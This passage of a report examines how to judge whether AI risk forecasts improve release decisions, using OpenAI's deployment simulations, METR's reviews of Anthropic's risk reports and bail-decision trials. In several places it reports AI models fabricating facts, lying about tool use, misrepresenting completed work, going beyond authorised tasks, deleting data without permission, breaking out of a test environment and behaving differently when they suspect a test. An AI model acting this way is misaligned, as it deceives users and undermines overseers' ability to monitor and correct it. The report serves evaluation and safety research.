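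Even so, the results suggest that early access for defenders is a harder baseline for cyber risk forecasts to beat than public release. A forecast that led a developer to choose early access for every model would seem valuable compared with always releasing publicly, but the developer could have chosen early access every time without a forecast.

### Whose costs and losses?

The release example adds up all the costs and losses, but the developer may bear only some of them. Suppose it pays the full cost of restriction or delay but suffers only a tenth of the harm from an incident. Its own expected expenses are $100p$ for full release, $20 + 20p$ for restricted release and 100 for delay. Restricting a model then lowers its expenses only if $p$ is above 25%. It would fully release both the 1% and the 10% models, so the forecast has no value to it, even though acting on the forecast would reduce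 the total expense by 12.

A more accurate forecast of the same models wouldn't help unless it identified some with a risk above 25%. If the developer were made responsible for more than a quarter of the harm, it would restrict the models with a 10% risk, and the forecast would become useful. An evaluator who considered only the developer's costs would miss this and blame the forecast.

Restriction and delay can also impose costs on the public. If restricting the model deprived other people of benefits worth 60, the total cost would be 80 and the threshold for society would rise from 2.5% to 10%. A developer that considered only its own cost of 20 but bore most of the harm from incidents could then be too cautious. Landolt and colleagues simulate a developer that weighs its private cost of delay against the benefit to defenders. They note that the developer may choose a shorter head start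 than would be best for society.

Competition makes the cost of delay especially hard to assess. If a developer loses customers to a competitor, most of that loss is the competitor's gain, so society may lose very little. Anthropic argues that delay can also harm society, because if careful developers pause while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful ones will be less able to do safety research. A developer has a commercial interest in believing this, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies include the risk they expect from competitors in their calculations, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Evaluators can calculate a forecast's value separately for the developer and the public, using each side's own costs and losses, and compare both with what the developer would otherwise have done.

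## Can forecasts of a model's misbehaviour beat a simple baseline?

When misbehaviour is common enough to count, an AI developer can check its forecasts against what happens after release. Williams and colleagues ran a detailed test of this kind at OpenAI, comparing a method called deployment simulation with two reference forecasts. One was based on difficult test prompts, and the other assumed that the previous model's observed rates would not change. The simulation was more accurate than the first but, on average, no more accurate than the second.

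### How deployment simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. Sample people's recent conversations with an earlier model at random, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Count how many replies show each known kind, use the rates as forecasts, and freeze both the forecasts and the counting procedure.
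5. After release, apply the same procedure to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. To count misbehaviours, they used a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, to judge whether each reply showed a particular one. Of the 20 categories they tracked, 11 are disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as inventing search results or claiming to have finished a task.

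The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team preregistered three hypotheses, meaning that it put them on record before looking at the outcomes:

- The simulation would be more accurate than the previous model's rates.
- The simulation would be more accurate than estimates from the test prompts.
- No new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT in about 3 or more of every 100,000 replies.

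The team filed its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. It later corrected an error in each of the two reference forecasts. The main results use the April forecasts and the corrected references, so OpenAI did not have these exact forecasts when it released the model.

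The third hypothesis held up. An automated search of the GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. This conclusion assumes that the search would find anything that appeared at least ten times in the sample. The main evidence for that assumption comes from GPT-5.1, which introduced "calculator hacking", where the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had looked something up. The search would have found this in a simulation before release, but this is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common.

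### Comparison with test prompts

The test prompts, which OpenAI uses in its launch decisions, come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. They are deliberately difficult, so models fail on them far more often than in ordinary use. To turn failure rates into forecasts, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category of disallowed content, on logarithmic scales, relating earlier models' failures on the prompts to their misbehaviour in real use. Each line used data from just three models. The comparison covers nine categories, the only ones with suitable prompts.

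The team scored forecasts with the logarithmic score. If the forecast rate is $p$ and $K$ of $N$ replies show the misbehaviour, the score is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\left[K \ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\right],$$

and lower is better. The simulation had the better score in six of the nine categories and on average, with a p-value of 0.0469. To get this figure, the team took the nine differences in score and reversed their signs in all 512 possible combinations. In 24 of them, the average favoured the simulation at least as much as it really had, and 24/512 is 0.0469. Because the team corrected the test-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes, it does not treat the result as confirmation of the hypothesis. With the original forecasts from before the release, the p-value was 0.13.

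The test prompts were also a weak comparison. GPT-5.4 did not fail on any prompt about non-violent crime, so the fitted line gave a rate of 0.7 per 100,000 replies, when the real rate was 11.4. The published scores show that reusing GPT-5.2's observed rates, which requires no simulation, would have achieved about 95% of the simulation's improvement over the test prompts.

### Comparison with the previous model's rates

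The other reference forecast was that each rate would stay the same. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for 11 of the 20 categories. In the other nine, all three figures were below 30.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
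| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |

The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.6567), so the first hypothesis has no support. The original pre-release forecasts did no better (p = 0.64).

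A few common behaviours largely determined the average. For rare events, the logarithmic score penalises an error of a given factor roughly in proportion to how often the event happens. Getting the rate of fabricated facts wrong by a factor of two therefore counts about 70 times as much as making the same error for extremist content, which occurred in only 4.6 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation's large success with lying about tools almost exactly offset its failure with fabricated facts, and its failure with calculator hacking left it with the worse average. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have had the better average. The score does not reflect how harmful each behaviour is.

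Some misbehaviours are always far more common than others, so even a crude forecast will correlate well with the observed rates. The correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale over all three forecast releases is therefore less impressive than it sounds. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) also reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be about 15 or 6.7. For GPT-5.4, assuming no change was also off by a median factor of about 1.5.

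The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in calculator hacking, which occurred about 21 times as often as forecast. Using GPT-5.2's rate as the prediction would also have been too low, but only by a factor of about three. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their errors are large enough to limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

### Why changes matter more than the average

The simulation did better where rates changed more. Its estimate was closer than the previous rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine more stable categories.

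This pattern could make the forecasts more useful than their average score suggests. Suppose a developer accepted the previous model's misbehaviour and plans to keep the same safeguards. A forecast of no change gives it no reason to revise that plan. If the rates do stay about the same, small errors in a better forecast probably won't matter either. The developer mainly needs to know when a behaviour is about to become much more common, or when a safeguard is no longer worth keeping. OpenAI likewise considers large changes the most important ones to forecast correctly.

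However, nobody knows before release which rates will change. Selecting categories by how much their rates later changed also puts the previous rate at a disadvantage, because it is bound to be wrong wherever the change was large. A fairer test for decisions is to select categories using the simulation's forecasts. In eight categories, the forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's observed rate by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation was closer to GPT-5.4's actual rate in four of them, and the previous rate was closer in the other four.

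The forecasts of direction did better. To predict whether a rate would rise or fall, Williams and colleagues compared simulations of the new and old models, so that errors common to both would tend to cancel out. Across the three releases, the rate for a category of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases, and the test prompts did so in seven. The simulation's one error was for sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it forecast that the rate would fall by a third, but the rate rose by two-thirds.

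Three of the test prompts' six mistakes were for extremist content. No model failed on any prompt in that category, so the results did not indicate a direction. Without those cases, the simulation scores nine out of ten and the test prompts score seven.

In the published results for disallowed content, the simulated rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 cases, and the real rate moved in the forecast direction in ten of them. This advantage does not depend on selecting cases by their outcomes, because these cases are defined by their simulated change. A developer could reasonably treat such a forecast as a reason to investigate, although it would be a poor guide to the exact rate. In GPT-5.4, seven of the 11 large changes were increases, and the simulation's forecast was too low for every one.

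### From forecast rates to decision value

Williams and colleagues scored the accuracy of forecast rates and directions. They did not specify how OpenAI would respond to each forecast, what the downsides of that response would be, or how high a rate would justify it, so the study can't show whether the forecasts were useful for making decisions. OpenAI reports that it has used the method to inform safeguards and release decisions, but gives no example of a decision that changed.

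OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the simulation forecast a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. OpenAI concluded that the rate was still low, that the model met its safety standard, and that the overall risk was not materially different. It did not say how large an increase would have led to a different conclusion, so outsiders can't tell whether any plausible forecast would have changed the decision.

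We can calculate decision value from the published GPT-5.4 rates if we invent a threshold, a cost and a loss, and keep them the same for every category for simplicity. Suppose a developer wants to act on any category of misbehaviour that will occur in more than 100 of every 100,000 replies. Acting means doing extra safety training for that category before release, which costs 1 unit and solves the problem. A developer that doesn't act loses 5 units if the rate exceeds 100.

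Five of the 20 actual rates were above 100. Someone relying on GPT-5.2's rates would have acted on three of those and missed the other two, sexual content and lying about tools, for a loss of 3 × 1 + 2 × 5 = 13. Someone relying on the simulation would have missed only sexual content, for a loss of 4 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 9. Neither would have acted unnecessarily. The second column below shows the same calculation with a threshold of 30.

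| Policy | Total expense, threshold of 100 | Total expense, threshold of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Act on no category | 25 | 50 |
| Act on every category | 20 | 20 |
| Follow GPT-5.2's rates | 13 | 23 |
| Follow the simulation | 9 | 26 |
| Follow perfect forecasts | 5 | 10 |

With a threshold of 100, the simulation saves 4 out of a possible 8 compared with following GPT-5.2's rates, a relative value of 0.5, even though its average score was worse. Its most heavily penalised error, on fabricated facts, did not lead to a wrong decision, because 127.2 and 322.3 are both above 100. Its forecast for sexual content was only 16% too low but still caused a miss. The whole saving comes from one category, lying about tools, so it is weak evidence that the simulation would be useful for another model.

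With a threshold of 30, the simulation does worse than GPT-5.2's rates. Ten categories were above 30, and the simulation missed four of them: hate, calculator hacking, claims of real-world experiences and emotional reliance. GPT-5.2's rates missed three and led to one unnecessary action. Acting on every category would have led to a lower loss than following either set of forecasts. Because the simulation underestimated the rates that rose, the developer might do better by acting at a lower forecast. Acting on any forecast above 15 would have reduced the simulation's loss from 26 to 20, but this only matches the loss from acting on every category, and the developer would have had to choose 15 without knowing the outcomes.

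The example also assumes that the loss jumps from 0 to 5 at the threshold. In reality, the loss would probably rise gradually with the number of bad replies, and it would differ greatly between categories. A developer might tolerate 100 needless requests for confirmation but not one reply with sexual content involving a child. The developer would need a separate threshold for each category, and OpenAI has not published any.

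### Graders, users and tools

The same grader labelled the simulated and the real replies. If it missed half the lies in each set, the forecast could match the observed rate perfectly even though both were half the true rate. Williams and colleagues used graders OpenAI had already validated, but they note that detecting deception often depends on reading the model's written reasoning. Future models might reason less openly or learn to hide their intentions.

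Changes in measurement can also make a fixed threshold useless. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimated that about 56 of every 100,000 replies would violate the company's harassment policy. The GPT-5.6 report gave a figure of 8.6 for that model but found no significant change in harassment between the two models, so most of the drop probably came from changes to the procedure. OpenAI had changed the simulation so much between the two reports that it could not fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts against what happened. It promised to prioritise such checks in future.

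Forecasts can also go wrong because people start using a model differently. To measure this, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new replies in both GPT-5.2's real conversations and its own. Comparing the two simulations shows the effect of using old conversations, while comparing the simulation of GPT-5.4's own conversations with its real replies shows how unrealistic the simulation is. Unrealistic simulation caused most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was generating replies with different software from ChatGPT's, which it has since corrected.

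That is encouraging, but these models were all fairly similar. A major new feature could change what people ask for, and old conversations would be of little help in predicting the results. Misbehaviour rates in a typical category also varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. The team suggests sampling only the most recent conversations. The previous model's rates from its last few weeks might also make a better reference forecast than its average over several months.

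Older conversations did make the forecasts worse in another test. WildChat is a public collection of conversations people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts still correctly predicted, 64% of the time, which of two models would misbehave more. Outside researchers could therefore make rough forecasts without access to private conversations.

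Tools are harder to simulate than chat. An AI agent might edit files or send messages, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast. So OpenAI has another language model make up the tools' responses, using the original conversation, a copy of the relevant code and records of earlier responses. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation of each session. The judge mistook the simulation for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. In OpenAI's reports on two later models, the figure was about 42%.

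Some evidence suggests that these forecasts correctly predict the direction of change. A simulation of employees' coding sessions predicted that seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, would be more common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' real use.

For the next major model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks that produced 34 serious warnings for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. If Astra behaved better because it suspected a test, the forecast would be too low. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious warnings than GPT-5.6 Sol after every task in which either model showed such awareness was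 excluded, although this can't rule out suspicions that the models didn't write down.

All of these results concern fairly common misbehaviour. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

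## How could one tell whether a forecast improved a release decision?

OpenAI reports that its deployment simulations have informed release decisions, but a forecast can inform a decision without improving it. To show an improvement, an evaluator has to establish three things:

1. The forecast could have come out differently, and probably would have if the risk had been different.
2. A different forecast would have led the developer to do something else.
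3. What the developer did had a better outcome than what it would otherwise have done.

Suppose a developer plans to release a model, receives a forecast of a 30% chance of a serious incident, and delays the release for a month to add safeguards. The first condition fails if the forecasting team gives 30% to every model. The second fails if the developer was going to delay anyway because its servers weren't ready. The third fails if the model would have caused no incident even without the delay, because the developer then gave up a month of revenue without preventing any harm. Sensible precautions often turn out to have been unnecessary, so it is fairer to apply the third condition to the average expense over many decisions than to a single outcome.

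### Could the forecast have come out differently?

In August 2026 Anthropic reported a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that its models pursue aims nobody intended. Its *Risk Report* (2026) bases this rating on a chain of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

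Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

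So the rating may well be right and still not meet the first condition. If Anthropic would also have given a dangerously misaligned model a low rating, the rating is a poor reason for release. This could happen if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The company lists this possibility among the report's limitations, and GPT-6 Astra did sometimes recognise tests.

The release example from earlier shows how much detection matters. There, 80% of models had a 1% chance of causing an incident, 20% had a 10% chance, and restricting every model cost 25.6 on average. Now suppose that an assessment gives a high rating to a fraction $d$ of the riskier models and a low rating to all the others. If the developer restricts the models with a high rating and releases the rest, its average expense is

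$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2d \times 40 + 0.2(1-d) \times 100 = 28 - 12d.$$

This is below 25.6 only if $d$ is greater than 0.2. An assessment that caught one in ten of the riskier models would be useless to this developer, even though it would rate 82% of all models correctly. An assessment that caught half of them would save 3.6 per model.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report, notes that the misalignment rating has risen from "very low" to "low" since the previous edition. The rating would presumably also be higher for a much more capable model, but it is less clear that it would be higher for an equally capable model with hidden misalignment.

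To test this, one team could train some models to be misaligned, and assessors could then rate a mixture of these and ordinary models without knowing which were which. The share of misaligned models that got a higher rating would estimate $d$. This estimate might be too high, since deliberate misalignment could be easier to find than accidental misalignment.

The METR review was not a test of this kind. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR had raised similar doubts in earlier reviews, though. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from models automating research was very low. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR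 agreed that the risk was low but warned that the evaluations could miss some misaligned reasoning.

### Would the developer have acted differently?

A rating of "low" covers a range of risks, and a developer might treat the top of that range differently from the bottom. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If crossing the threshold triggers extra requirements, two assessors who both call the risk low but disagree about whether it was crossed could lead the company to act differently. A change from "very low" to "low" might not affect what the company does. An evaluator therefore needs to know which results would have led Anthropic to restrict a model.

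OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is a clearer case. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October. In internal tests, it was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

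OpenAI used behaviour in tests to predict behaviour with real users, so the test results were a kind of forecast, although OpenAI did not publish a probability of harm. The results could have come out differently, and OpenAI would probably have kept to its plan if they had been better, so the case seems to meet the first two conditions. There is some doubt about the second, because outsiders don't know how firm the October date was. CBS News also notes that the decision followed months of reports of AI agents misbehaving, including two OpenAI models that broke out of a test environment and breached another company. OpenAI might therefore have held the model back even if its results had been somewhat better.

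### Outcomes that nobody observes

The third condition is much harder to check because it depends on a counterfactual outcome, the result of an action that nobody took. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra, the model might have deleted customers' files and lied about it, or it might have caused no more trouble than the models people were already using. In either case, OpenAI's records will show no harm to the public from the model, because the public never used it.

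OpenAI's decision also had a downside that is hard to observe. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task becomes difficult, and said that GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Users therefore lost a model that might have finished more of their work.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) praised the decision the day after the news broke, pointing out that a model prone to both deception and overreach is potentially dangerous. That judgement is reasonable given what the tests found, but it isn't evidence that the tests lead to good decisions, because it assumes the tests were right.

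Developers face the same difficulty when they assess their own decisions. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reprints a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's Mythos models. Anthropic had them in February 2026 but did not make models of this class generally available until June, after improving its safeguards. Amodei thinks the delay probably used up much of the company's several-month lead over competitors, but allowed many companies to secure their systems first. Anthropic can count those companies, but the number of attacks they avoided depends on what attackers would have done with the models in the spring.

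When a developer uses forecasts to decide which models to release, it can later check only the forecasts for the models it released, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 80 models a 2% chance of causing an incident and each of 20 others a 30% chance, and the developer releases only the 80. If two of them cause incidents, the 2% forecasts look about right. Nobody can check the 30% forecasts, because the developer never released those models.

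The outcomes for the 20 withheld models are unknown, so the average Brier score for their 30% forecasts could range from 0.09, if none would have caused an incident, to 0.49, if all would have. A forecaster who is good at recognising safe models could still greatly exaggerate the danger of the others, so the developer can't assume that the 30% forecasts are as well calibrated as the 2% ones. If the forecaster does exaggerate, the developer would withhold many harmless models and couldn't detect the mistake from its records.

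A restricted release gives a developer some of the missing information. The developer will see how vetted customers use the model, although the people it is most worried about probably won't be among them.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasts can also look wrong because people acted on them. If a forecast of 30% leads a developer to add safeguards and no incident follows, the forecast may have been mistaken, or the safeguards may have prevented the incident. In some cases no forecast can be right. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Policymakers introduce social distancing if the forecast chance of many infections is above one half, and distancing always works. A forecast above one half therefore leads to few infections, and any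 lower forecast leads to many.

The solution is to make a separate forecast for each action. In the Covid-19 example, the forecaster would give a 100% chance of many infections without distancing and 0% with it, and both forecasts would be correct. A forecaster advising an AI developer could likewise give one probability of an incident after full release and another after restricted release.

Conditional forecasts work in this way only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the developer's action. A published warning that a model is unusually good at finding software flaws might attract attackers, or prompt companies to fix their software, whatever the developer does. Giving the forecast to the developer privately would then be safer.

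These forecasts are also hard to score because the evaluator sees only the outcome of the action the developer chose. In the same release example, restriction costs 20 and an incident costs 1,000. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing an incident if the developer fully releases it and a 0.4% chance if they restrict it.

| Forecast for full release | Forecast for restricted release | Developer's choice | Developer's expected expense | Forecaster's expected Brier score |
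|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (honest) | 0.4% | full release | 20 | 0.0196 |
| 5% (exaggerated) | 0.4% | restricted release | 24 | 0.0040 |

Exaggerating the danger of full release steers the developer towards an outcome that is easier to predict and improves the forecaster's expected score by about 80%. The developer is worse off, and nobody will ever test the 5%. Boeken and colleagues describe a similar case in which lying improves the expected Brier score from 0.25 to about 0.19 but halves the decision maker's chance of success. They also prove that ordinary proper scores can't guarantee honest forecasts, even for the action people take, if there are no limits on how people may respond to forecasts.

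One proposed solution is to pay the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out. In the example, the forecaster would then share the developer's extra expense of 4 and would have no reason to exaggerate. The forecaster would want the developer to choose the best action, but any forecast that led to that action would earn the same, so 0.1% would pay as much as 2%. Adding a small bonus based on a proper score can reward accuracy about the action taken, as long as the bonus is too small to make a worse action worth recommending. No such scheme can force the forecaster to be accurate about the other action. Payment based on the developer's results also gives the forecaster no reason to consider harm to other people.

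The other solution is to remove the advantage of predictable outcomes from the score. Suppose the forecaster gives a probability $f$ for one action, the developer takes that action $n$ times, and harm follows a fraction $\hat{p}$ of the time. The score for that action is

$$(\hat{p} - f)^2 - \frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n-1},$$

where the second term estimates how much of the squared gap is due to chance. If the forecaster says 5% and harm follows eight of 100 restricted releases, the squared gap is 0.0009 and the correction is about 0.0007, so the result is only weak evidence that the forecast was too low. The formula needs at least two outcomes for each action that the developer takes, and in practice it needs many more. That could be possible for routine updates, but major models differ so much that few of them would belong in the same group.

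### Recording the decision in advance

Developers can collect much better evidence about the second condition at almost no expense. Before the forecast arrives, the people responsible for a release write down what they would do without it and which forecasts would change their minds, and give a copy to someone outside the team. After seeing the forecast, they record the final decision and anything else they have learned in the meantime. If they had planned to release the model unless the forecast exceeded 5%, and the company restricted it after a forecast of 12%, there is good reason to think that the forecast changed the decision.

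People could still manipulate such a record. A safety team that wanted to look influential might write down a reckless plan so that the forecast would seem to have prevented it. Managers might also put less effort into the first plan if they know a forecast is coming. Comparing the recorded plans with similar decisions the company made before it used forecasts would give some idea of how realistic the plans are.

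The developer can also record what its baseline policy would have done with each release. When the policy and the forecast lead to the same action, no outcome is missing, so the evaluator can concentrate on the cases where they differ.

Suppose a developer makes 50 minor releases, and its baseline policy agrees with the forecast-based decision on 44 of them. In the other six cases, the developer restricted four models that the policy would have released, and released two that the policy would have restricted. Neither of those two caused an incident. For simplicity, suppose also that each restriction costs 20 and prevents all harm, and that each incident costs 1,000. The developer spent 80 on restrictions. The policy would have spent 40 on restrictions, plus 1,000 for each of the four models that would have caused an incident if released without restriction. The forecasts therefore either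 lost the developer 40 or saved it between 960 and 3,960.

This range is too wide to settle whether the forecasts helped. They had positive expected value if the four restricted models had, on average, more than a 1% chance of causing an incident. Independent experts could examine those four models closely, which would be much easier than reviewing all 50.

### Randomising who receives the forecast

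A randomised trial can measure whether forecasts improve outcomes without anyone guessing what would have happened in a particular case. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this when the decision maker observes only some outcomes. Its example is a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether to release people after an arrest or require them to post cash bail. A scoring system, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history to estimate the risk that a person will commit a new crime or miss a court date, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers gave the judge the recommendation in a random half of cases.

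The same method would work for an AI developer that has to decide thousands of requests for access to a restricted model. Imagine that staff see a risk forecast for a random half of 2,000 requests, with these results:

| | With forecast | Without forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Granted, no incident | 720 | 700 |
| Granted, incident | 15 | 25 |
| Refused | 265 | 275 |

The developer can see directly that the forecasts prevented ten harmful approvals. It can't see how many of the refused applicants were harmless, but random assignment should give each group about the same number of applicants who would cause no incident if granted access. If staff with forecasts approved 20 more of these harmless applicants, they must have refused 20 fewer. Apart from chance variation, the forecasts therefore reduced harmful approvals by ten per thousand and refusals of harmless applicants by 20 per thousand.

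Ben-Michael and colleagues' main result is that a trial can measure how much forecasts change the number of needless refusals, even though it can't measure the total with or without them. Multiplying the change in each kind of error by the loss from that error, then adding the results, gives the decision value of the forecasts. If the loss is 1,000 for an incident and 20 for a needless refusal, the forecasts reduced the total loss by 10,400 over 1,000 requests.

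In Dane County, the analysis covered 1,891 cases, and about a quarter of the people involved were arrested for a new crime. Seeing the recommendation increased the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points, but the decisions did not significantly improve, and the overall error rate stayed about the same. The forecasts met the first two conditions to some extent and, as far as the trial could detect, failed the third. These are interim results from about 40% of the cases in the trial, and the researchers present them mainly as an illustration of the method.

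They also asked what would have happened if the judge had followed every recommendation. The trial didn't test that, so it could give only a range of possible answers. The range narrows as the judge and the system agree more often, just as it does for a baseline policy that was never put into practice. It was still narrow enough to show that always following the system would have led to substantially more needless bail.

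An important limitation of the method is that it counts a decision to impose bail as correct if the person would have committed a crime after release, whether or not bail prevented the crime. It would likewise count an AI developer's refusal as correct if the applicant would have used the model in an attack, and so would overstate the benefit of the refusal if the applicant carried out the same attack with a competitor's model.

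The forecast must also affect outcomes only through the decision under study. If staff shared a worrying forecast with engineers, who improved the safeguards for everyone, applicants in the group without forecasts would benefit too, and the trial would underestimate the forecasts' value. Staff might also apply what they learned from one forecast to later cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only each person's first arrest to reduce this kind of spillover.

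Developers make too few major releases for a trial comparing decisions made with and without a forecast. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the incident rate from 2% to 1%, a developer would need around 2,300 decisions in each group. Hiding a forecast of serious danger from the people deciding on a release would also be hard to justify. A developer could instead have two panels review the same release, give the forecast to only one, and compare their recommendations before showing the forecast to both. This would measure the forecast's effect on decisions but not on harm.

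Trials in other fields show that giving people predictions may not improve outcomes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which caseworkers could see a tool's advice on which employment programme would suit each jobseeker, but largely ignored it. In a six-year trial at Georgia State University, by contrast, an advising programme that used student data raised graduation rates by seven percentage points, though some of that gain may have come from the advising itself rather than the predictions.

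### The dispute over forecasting's record

In 2026, critics within the effective altruism movement argued that its donors should stop funding forecasting. One of them, a successful forecaster, estimated that close to $100 million had been spent on it so far. Charities that distribute malaria nets or campaign against cages for hens can point to lives saved and hens freed, but the critic saw little evidence that any forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision about something donors care about.

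The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which has received much of this money, replied that forecasts had informed some very important decisions. The institute had worked with AI companies on their safety frameworks (or scaling policies) and had advised senior US national security officials. Most of the details were confidential, although the institute had shared case studies with its funders. The chief executive conceded that forecasting research had had far less impact than its supporters once hoped, and that conditional forecasts were hard to fit to decision makers' needs.

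One of the institute's examples is public. Participants in a forecasting tournament it ran predicted that AI models would soon reach the top scores on most existing benchmarks. Coefficient Giving, a large funder, later cited the tournament when it announced grants for better benchmarks. The forecasters could have predicted slower progress, so the example meets the first condition. The institute says it was told that the tournament played a role in the grant programme. This is some evidence for the second condition, but the funder might have started a similar programme anyway. Nobody has yet shown that the new benchmarks led to better decisions.

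The scaling policies are harder to assess. If forecasts led a company to require stronger safeguards at a certain level of capability, they could affect every later release that reaches that level. An evaluator who used the finished policy as the baseline would miss this effect, because the forecasts had already shaped it. The right baseline is the policy the company would have adopted without the forecasts. But forecasts can also make a policy worse. One commenter pointed out that many skilled forecasters think an AI catastrophe is very unlikely, and worried that their advice had made companies less cautious. Others complained that the institute's defenders assumed its influence was good.

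The critics are right that no one has publicly demonstrated an improvement. That is only weak evidence that there hasn't been one, since outsiders wouldn't see a confidential success. The comparison with malaria nets is also somewhat unfair, because researchers can test nets on thousands of households, while a company writes its scaling policy once. Still, confidentiality explains why the institute can't publish the details, but it gives outsiders no reason to believe that the decisions improved. The funders who have read the case studies have an interest in thinking that their money was well spent.

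An independent reviewer could do more to settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that outsiders can report usefully on confidential evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, but METR could still publish its overall conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Someone with no stake in the institute could likewise review its case studies and publish how many meet each of the three conditions, without naming the companies or describing their decisions.

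## Why does a track record say so little when the harm is rare?

A record of 100 releases without a serious incident is only weak evidence that a developer's releases are safe. If each release has a 1% chance of causing an incident, the chance of 100 harmless releases in a row is still about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). If the risk is 0.1% per release, the chance is about 90%. The record is therefore only about 2.5 times as likely at the lower rate. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about 71%.

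To rule out a rate $r$ with 95% confidence, the developer needs enough harmless releases, $n$, that a run of that length would have less than a 5% chance at that rate:

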